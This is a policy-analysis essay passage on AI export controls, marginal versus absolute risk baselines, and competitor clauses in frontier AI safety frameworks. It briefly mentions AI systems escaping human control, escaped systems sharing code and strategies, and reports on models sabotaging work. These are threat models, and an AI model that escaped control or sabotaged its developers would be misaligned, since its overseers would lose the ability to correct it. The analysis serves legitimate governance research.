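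GAO's two criticisms are in tension, because if clusters could already exceed the limit, it hardly mattered whether Unisys had competitors. The State Department made roughly this argument. GAO replied that clusters are harder to run than to build, and cited an October 2001 Defense Department analysis that found a cluster did not match a single powerful machine. Foreign buyers could therefore use clusters to get the same number of operations without getting the same ability.

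The law also required the president to assess the military uses of the newly decontrolled computers and their effect on national security, and GAO found these parts of the justification inadequate too. An Energy Department report had concluded that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the new limit on the market and on what it believed it could control. The United States had also changed its limit alone, while its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates such controls, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS.

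The limit on computers therefore followed the market almost as closely as a limit tied automatically to it would have. But each change required a dated decision with a written reason that auditors could check, and in 2002 they found that the reason given was wrong.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

On January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, and Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced ones. The rule also extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. A developer would need a licence to send such weights abroad if it had trained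 the model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

The rule exempted published weights entirely. It also exempted closed models that had taken fewer operations to train than the most advanced published model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that this allowed the scale "to float upwards". If C is the number of operations used to train a closed model, and C_open is the number used for the most advanced published model, the closed model needed a licence only if

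C ≥ 10²⁶ and C ≥ C_open.

In January 2025 the second condition made no difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model of the previous year, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which was below the existing limit of 10²⁶. If a Chinese company had then published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, the limit for American closed models would have tripled that day, and a company with a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ could have sent its weights abroad without this licence. A later release trained with 8 × 10²⁶ would have raised the limit again. Neither increase would have required an official to make a finding or report to Congress.

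Counting training operations is a crude way to compare models. If an open model matched the best closed models with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, everyone would have access to that ability, but the limit would not move. The clause could also exempt too many models, because a closed model trained with fewer operations than an open one may still be better at dangerous tasks. Companies would have had to classify their own models, although they could have consulted official guidance or asked BIS for a ruling. Developers do not always publish how much computing they used, so a company might not have known the current limit.

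### Withdrawal and replacement

The government never enforced these provisions. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's obligations were to begin, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that BIS did not specifically address the controls on weights.

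A year after the announcement, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the blanket refusal to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. Relaxing the control by press release left companies less certain of their position than any of the earlier changes to the computer limit had.

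In the meantime, the government controlled two models by name. On June 12, 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to them. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government had lifted the controls by mid-July. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that no such review was required. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department could in principle have put the models in a category on its control list instead. The order contained no computing threshold, so the release of a comparable open model would not have ended it.

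BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in an interim final rule effective November 19, 2026, and the control on model weights presumably lapsed with it. The new rule is about computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using advanced American chips now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for companies headquartered in the US. Chips are much easier to keep scarce than model weights, because anyone who can download the weights has a copy.

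### China's draft of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal exempts anything already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes. The public could comment until November 15, and exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until the final list takes effect. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would not cover foreign customers who use Chinese models through apps, websites or programming interfaces.

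Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine, sets out the thresholds. The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The first two criteria are fixed thresholds, and the first is the same number the Americans chose. The ranking changes as new models appear. A model that takes little computing to train can enter the top ten and become controlled, even though the American threshold would have missed it. It leaves the top ten once enough better models appear, from any country, without any official having to act. But a model above either fixed threshold stays restricted however far it falls in the ranking.

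Rong compares four Chinese models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 each have more than two trillion parameters. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt from restriction because their weights are public, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and therefore not exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but its ranking would still subject it to restriction if its weights were not public.

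### Whether one release should free the rest

The argument for tying export controls to availability is the same one Congress accepted in 1979. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and requiring a licence to export a closed model that is weaker than an open one denies a rival government very little. It also takes up the time of officials who could be checking more dangerous exports. In January 2002 American inspectors had more than 700 outstanding checks on how buyers in China were using exported computers.

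The objection is that the least cautious developer sets the level of control for everyone. If twenty companies keep their weights private and one publishes, a clause like the American one loosens the control on all twenty. The publisher might even be in the country that the control was aimed at. How much a single release changes depends on the rule:

| Rule | Effect when a competitor makes an equivalent available |
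|---|---|
| Foreign availability, 1979 | Commerce investigates, and lifts the control if the supply is good and large enough, unless the president objects |
| Mass-market encryption | None, because each product qualifies by how its own maker sells it |
| Limits on computer speed | None until the president raises the number |
| AI Diffusion Rule | The limit rises at once for every closed model, if the equivalent took enough computing to train |
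| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | None |
| China's draft | The published model is exempt, and closed equivalents stay restricted unless they qualified only by ranking and have left the top ten |

The American clause was meant to free only models less advanced than one already public, which weakens the objection. If the comparison were accurate, a rival that published its best model to loosen American controls would gain access only to models worse than its own. The objection therefore depends mostly on how accurate the comparison is, and past comparisons of computers were unreliable. Officials counted ten suppliers when there was only one, and clusters that reached the right speed on paper were harder to use. For AI, the gap between open and closed models is larger in cybersecurity than in general ability, so comparing models by training operations could free a closed model that is much better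 at cyberattacks than any model available to download.

Mistakes would also be hard to correct. Under the 1979 law, the president could keep a control despite foreign supply, and a limit on computer speed could in principle come down again. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the limit under the American clause could only have risen until BIS amended it.

China's draft avoids the objection by exempting only the technology that is itself public. As a result, it may restrict ERNIE 5.0 even though anyone can download a model of similar size. It could also encourage companies to publish restricted weights. If publication removes a control completely, a company that cannot get a licence to sell its weights to one foreign customer could release them to everyone instead. The ministry has promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a new release of a restricted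 model might still need permission. The American rule had no such requirement because it exempted published weights outright.

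## Fixed and moving risk baselines in AI safety frameworks, from 2023

Under the 1979 export law, American officials asked whether a rival could buy an equivalent computer elsewhere. AI developers ask a similar question before releasing a model. For example, they test how far someone could get in building a biological weapon with the model's help, and compare that with how far the same person could get without it. The difference is the model's *marginal risk*. *Absolute risk* is the total risk of a catastrophe, combining its likelihood and severity, regardless of how much one model adds.

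Developers prefer marginal risk partly because they can measure it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are too rare for their absolute probability to be estimated reliably, but a comparison can be meaningful without that estimate. Safeguards also have drawbacks. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain material found in every biology textbook annoys students without preventing misuse.

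### The 2024 debate on open models

The idea of judging a model's risk against the help people can already get elsewhere became prominent in a dispute over open-weight models. During 2023 some researchers warned that these models could help people make biological weapons. In February 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that most research on misuse had not made this comparison. If a search engine already gives the same help, the model adds little danger.

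The method proposed by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues starts from a particular threat, such as a criminal sending phishing emails. The analyst works out how much of that harm happens without open models, and how well existing defences such as spam filters contain it. The analyst then asks how much harm open models add and whether the defences could contain the extra harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of them. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency relied on the same concept of added risk when it advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for the time being.

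This comparison included whatever technology people already had, so its baseline could move. That hardly mattered in 2024, when few tools of any kind gave serious help with weapons. It matters more in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which would set scrutiny by how a model compares with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One that matches them would get standard tests, and one well below them only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry. A developer could avoid most of the scrutiny by waiting, because a model that needed standard tests one year might need only simplified evaluation the next, once the closed models had improved.

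Measuring an open model by how far it trails the best closed models also understates the risk its release adds, since users can remove the safeguards from an open model but not from an equally capable closed one.

### Possible baselines

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, and total risk where AI creates a new one, such as a system that escapes human control. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise can mean very different numbers of deaths. Heart disease caused by blocked arteries kills about nine million people a year, so a 5% rise would mean about 450,000 more deaths, while a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks would mean less than one.

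Someone still has to choose the baseline, and the options behave very differently over time.

| The test compares the model with | What moves the baseline |
|---|---|
| A world without AI | Changes in other technology, such as cheaper laboratory equipment |
| The tools of a stated year | Nothing, until the company amends its policy |
| A human expert | Changes in human skill |
| The company's own previous model | Each of the company's releases |
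| The best model anyone offers | Any developer's release |

A world without AI is the most natural baseline, but it gets harder to describe as AI use spreads. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each risk without language models, mostly from historical frequencies and past incidents, and then adds their effect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for crimes such as phishing and ransomware. The baseline figures have to come from years when criminals got little benefit from AI, because newer crime statistics include AI-assisted attacks. The evidence for this baseline therefore gets older every year. Loss of control has no such baseline, because the risk does not exist without AI.

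Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. When a railway signalling system that passes this test replaces an old one, total risk stays level or falls. But a new AI model usually joins the models already in use, and a marginal risk test typically tolerates a small increase, so total risk can rise.

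### Which companies fix a date

Anthropic (2023) published the first safety framework. It defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". The policy measured risk against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems but otherwise changed with the world. Anthropic could lower a model's safety level if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but not because another company's language model supplied that information. Anthropic said it excluded other companies' models to avoid a "race to the bottom".

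IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an early think-tank critique, objected to a tentative Anthropic threshold that would have required the risk of misuse with AI to roughly equal the risk without it. The risk without AI is uncertain and could fluctuate, so the critique recommended an absolute limit.

By 2025 Anthropic was comparing the risk its models posed before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include the largest American developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then set safeguards intended to reduce that risk to "acceptable levels", an absolute standard.

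Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still refers to 2023 in one place. A model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without that footnote, the threshold could become harder to cross as rival models improved, since the team could get the same help from one of them. But the footnote gives the date only as an example, and the threshold for known weapons has no date and depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical education.

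Anthropic may also argue that its systems add little to risks that other developers create anyway. If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. The company has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

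OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) uses 2021 as a reference year. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the danger is "net new". This means that people could not bring about the outcome without frontier AI, using only existing tools, such as those available as of 2021. A model crosses the main biology threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

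The two-year gap between the baselines makes a large difference because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Under OpenAI's baseline, all the help a chatbot gives counts as new, while under Anthropic's example, only help beyond what GPT-4 and its contemporaries could give would count.

OpenAI set a baseline year for only some of its thresholds. Its main cybersecurity threshold covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. If other companies' models remove those bottlenecks first, a later OpenAI model might not cross it. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline year is 2024. The most serious level includes a model that lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

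Anthropic's version of the research threshold shows that a past baseline and a no-AI baseline can lead to opposite conclusions. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at twice the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without significant help from AI. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Measured against a no-AI baseline, the same progress would show a large effect from AI.

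At other companies, the baseline includes current models. Williams and colleagues report that Meta's February 2025 framework sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reaches the highest level only if the scenario would not happen without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would meet a literal reading of that test, though Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies it. Microsoft considers how much ability a model adds beyond what currently available tools provide, including open-weight models, so each strong open release can reduce the marginal risk of Microsoft's next model. Amazon looks for a "material" gain over publicly available research and existing tools.

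A company that sets a fixed baseline date may use it only to judge whether a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI's advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient. The 2025 policies of OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed the companies to relax safeguards if a rival released a comparable model without them.

### How small increases add up

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) examined the choice of baseline. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent in their policies about which one they meant, and warned that under post-AI baselines each model can look safe while the total risk becomes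 unacceptable.

Suppose a company may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the risk from the most dangerous model available, and each release uses the whole allowance. After *n* releases, the risk is 1.05ⁿ times its starting level.

| Release | Compared with the best available model | Compared with the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% more, passes | 5% more, passes |
| 2nd | 5% more, passes | 10% more, fails |
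| 10th | 5% more, passes | 63% more, fails |
| 20th | 5% more, passes | 165% more, fails |

Twenty releases multiply the risk by about 2.65. If the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 a year at the start, it is now about 1 in 380, even though every release passed. With a fixed baseline, the second release would have failed.

Many real releases add no risk, and better defences can reduce it. But several groups worry that risk could still build up over successive releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "boiling frog" dynamic in which absolute risk rises undetected. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

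The machine learning researcher David Krueger adds that a company can pass such a test by splitting the same increase in risk into smaller releases over the same period. Four steps of 5% add up to more than 20%, which the company could not have added in one release. Increases from different developers also add up, so if ten companies each add 1% a month, the risk rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. Krueger notes that a limit on the rate of increase would deal with the smaller steps, but nobody seems to have proposed one.

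### The case against a fixed baseline

The Frontier Model Forum describes fixed baselines as consistent and clear, but raises three objections. A company that keeps a fixed baseline may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and it may not be able to maintain that baseline for long without industry-wide or international standards. Threats also change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

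The last objection is the most serious because it concerns the measurement's accuracy. Suppose better laboratory kits raise a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure from 2% in 2023 to 6% in 2028, and a new AI model raises it to 7%. Compared with 2023, the model appears to add five percentage points, but four of them come from the kits. A company can avoid this error by fixing only the AI in its baseline and letting everything else change, as Anthropic did in its first policy. It would then find that the model adds one point, if earlier AI models add nothing.

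The other two objections concern the burden a fixed baseline puts on the company. They help explain why one developer may abandon its baseline when others don't have one, but they aren't evidence that the risk has fallen. They are also much weaker against a baseline that binds every developer.

The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards as strict as the industry's current level, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check them. This would make the baseline a kind of industry custom. It would stop any one company from falling behind, but all of them could still lower their standards together.

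### Dividing a risk among several developers

More broadly, Krueger objects that other fields would not accept marginal risk as an excuse. He imagines a biology laboratory so poorly secured that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Another laboratory being equally careless would not make this acceptable. The example is a good answer to anyone who excuses danger by pointing at others, but it doesn't count against marginal risk as a measure. Two such laboratories together have a 1.99% chance of starting a pandemic each month, so the second one's marginal risk of 0.99 percentage points is nearly as high as its absolute risk.

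Marginal risk is much smaller than absolute risk only when the harm would probably happen anyway. Krueger originally argued that appealing to marginal risk could not help AI developers much. With three to ten companies at the frontier, each one's marginal risk should be about a third to a tenth of the total, and he considered even a tenth of the risk of human extinction unacceptable.

A reader replied that the risk can't simply be divided among developers. Suppose each of *k* developers has an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first such system determines the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ᵏ).

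| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds only 2.9 points, about a thirtieth of the total. Krueger accepted the correction but noted that his simpler calculation works better when the risks are small, and that more developers may intensify competition, which the example ignores. Developers also use similar technology, so their risks are correlated, which makes each one's marginal share even smaller.

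The corrected arithmetic makes marginal risk look worse as a test for permission. Each of the three developers can truthfully report that it adds 2.9 percentage points of risk, given the other two. The reports total less than 9 points, while the chance of catastrophe is 89%. A regulator that allowed anyone adding less than 5 points to continue would approve all three, and would need the absolute figure to see the problem.

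### What the control group can use

An experiment's baseline is whatever the control group has access to. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

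The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on some measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and AI users got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

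The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates they saw, they had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The control group's internet access was more restricted than normal. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, and participants could read forums but not post questions. Four of the 76 reported occasionally using AI tools anyway, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

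The researchers could block AI tools but probably not everything those tools had already produced, such as web pages written with a chatbot's help. They also gave all participants four hours of training in using language models before dividing them into groups. The internet had changed since 2021, the year in OpenAI's threshold. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and YouTube had four more years of videos by 2025. The trial therefore measured what AI chatbots added to the rest of the 2025 internet. This is a reasonable version of the no-AI baseline, but it doesn't match the fixed-date baseline in either company's policy.

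Suppose 10% of novices succeed at some task with AI blocked, 20% with ordinary search that includes AI answers, and 22% with a new model. The new model more than doubles the success rate compared with no AI, but raises it by only a tenth compared with ordinary search. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers need about 140 people in each group for the first comparison and about 6,500 for the second. A company that ran the smaller trial with ordinary search as its control would almost always find no significant difference, even if each new model helped a little more than the last.

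A trial could include all three groups and report both differences. Researchers who want a dated baseline could also give a group the best models from that year, if they still have access to them. Anyone who kept a copy of an open 2023 model can still use it. But the best model of 2023, GPT-4, was closed, so outsiders can repeat that comparison only if OpenAI lets them use it.

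## Safety commitments that depend on competitors, 2024 to 2026

A company may ask whether its safeguards still do any good once a rival has dropped its own. Several companies have addressed this in advance with a *competitor clause*, a provision that makes a company's safeguards depend on what other developers do. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in London, found that at least six of these took competitors' models into account in some way.

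### From an emergency exception to a general clause

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and only in consultation with governments. Its example was a case in which a developer was so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this exception with a much broader footnote that no longer required an emergency. The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that case. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic could therefore act on a forecast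 of what a rival would do. The footnote stayed in the policy until February 2026.

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, did not make its commitments depend on competitors. The February 2025 version added that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. The company removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower clause that lets it protect a model's weights less strictly if the model's capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This is the easiest kind of competitor clause to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent is easy to get. The September version also describes some safeguards as much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

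OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, has the most conditions. It applies if the company can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model that has a dangerous capability but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, but only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

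OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer sets a minimum that can fall if that developer weakens its own. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still keep its promise, and if the rival then fell to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself.

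### What a company would have to find out

Before a company can properly use such a clause, it has to establish that a rival's model has passed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks don't explain how companies would do any of this.

Companies find it hard to judge whether even their own models have reached a capability threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter ASL-3 protections, which include filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security, while it was still working out whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have only published test results, which can be incomplete or flattering. If it overestimates the rival model's capabilities, it may lower its own safeguards unnecessarily.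 Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models.

Safeguards are even harder to compare from outside. Companies keep some secret and apply others before a model's release, and those may leave no obvious trace in its answers. Two developers can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that a company under commercial pressure will tend to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

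Whether total risk stays level depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist seeking help with a weapon, it stays level only under three conditions:

- Criminals know that the rival's less protected model exists and can help them. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, because criminals may simply use the best-known model.
- They can switch to it easily. This too is questionable, especially if the rival's model is an open one that they would have to run themselves.
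- They gain nothing from using both models together. This is unlikely, since one model may be good at the steps where the other is weak.

Accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful health advice, happen to whoever is using the product and don't require a criminal who seeks out the weakest model. A company that drops a safeguard therefore causes more accidents even if a rival has already dropped it. Suppose a safeguard cuts serious accidents from one a month per million users to one per ten million. A rival with 100 million users drops it and causes 100 accidents a month. A company with 300 million users causes 30 a month if it keeps the safeguard and 300 if it doesn't, so following the rival would raise the total from 130 to 400.

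Loss of control over an AI system is more like an accident than misuse, in that each poorly controlled model adds its own chance of escape. Williams and colleagues also warn that escaped systems could exchange code and strategies. The reasoning behind competitor clauses is therefore weakest for loss of control, which safety frameworks treat as among the most serious dangers.

Companies could weaken safety standards even if they made every assessment correctly. Standards could fall suddenly if one company abandons a safeguard and others follow to avoid losing customers, or gradually if each company allows a small increase in risk and the increases compound.

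Legal liability creates some pressure against weakening safeguards. A company that weakens one would struggle to argue in court that it did not foresee the danger, and showing that others were just as careless may not help. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that its own failure made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

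### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Until 2026 Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped the commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, and gave competitors as the main reason.

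Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, in which each developer would gain if all of them were careful but loses by being careful alone. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models and to influence the industry, and the world could end up less safe. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

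Much of this argument depends on how much good a company does by staying at the frontier, which the company has to judge for itself. Any developer that considers itself more careful than average can reason the same way, and if they all do, none of them will pause. The argument is also weaker if a pause would persuade other developers to slow down or governments to act.

Anthropic had other reasons too. It said in its announcement that capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Meanwhile, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve the security needed for later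 models. RAND, a research institute, has defined five levels of protection for model weights and judged that the highest, meant to stop the most capable intelligence agencies, was "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Its more demanding recommendation for the industry is that, at the higher thresholds, developers make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. This would probably require security around RAND's fourth level.

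The recommended security level depends on who joins a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers would need to defend their models against the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime, but not against other members. If a powerful state joined, the required security could fall.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict future safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it begins with more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when evidence about rivals is poor, because the starting safeguards then stay in place, and these are now the modest ones. However, the old policy could in principle have let Anthropic loosen any safeguard, whereas ASL-3 is now a minimum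 that applies whatever rivals do.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. The old policy required a detailed case that misalignment risks were under control once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not think Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed this line, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, for models that dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic still covered the subject in the reports it had already been publishing on the risk of sabotage by its models, but the policy no longer required a detailed case at the old threshold.

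### Reactions to the dropped pause

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gave his own view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the day of the release. He expected the change to upset some people, and noted that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted, though, that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

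Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but became more favourable. They thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also asked why Anthropic, which blamed a collective action problem, was not campaigning harder for regulation, and thought it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on safety goals.

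But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They welcomed the new requirements to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from the company's models, though both still rely mainly on Anthropic's assessment of itself. They wrote that the policy's overall effect would depend on how Anthropic used it and how others responded.

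### When Anthropic promises to slow down

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and the company's policy page still listed it as current on December 2. Its appendix on competitors describes three scenarios. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
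|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
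| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

The first promise lasts only as long as the company's lead, so it weakens as capabilities spread faster. A company four months ahead would have at most about four months to make its model safe before the promise ended. If several developers are close together, the promise may never take effect, because there will be no clear evidence that competitors are far behind.

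The second promise can fail because of a single competitor. If five rivals have highly capable models, and each independently has a 90% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all five can is about 59%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival.

Neither promise to delay applies in the situation that the collective action argument describes, a close race in which at least one developer is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its appendix does not cover, but this is a statement of intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point about the company as a whole in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), writing that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

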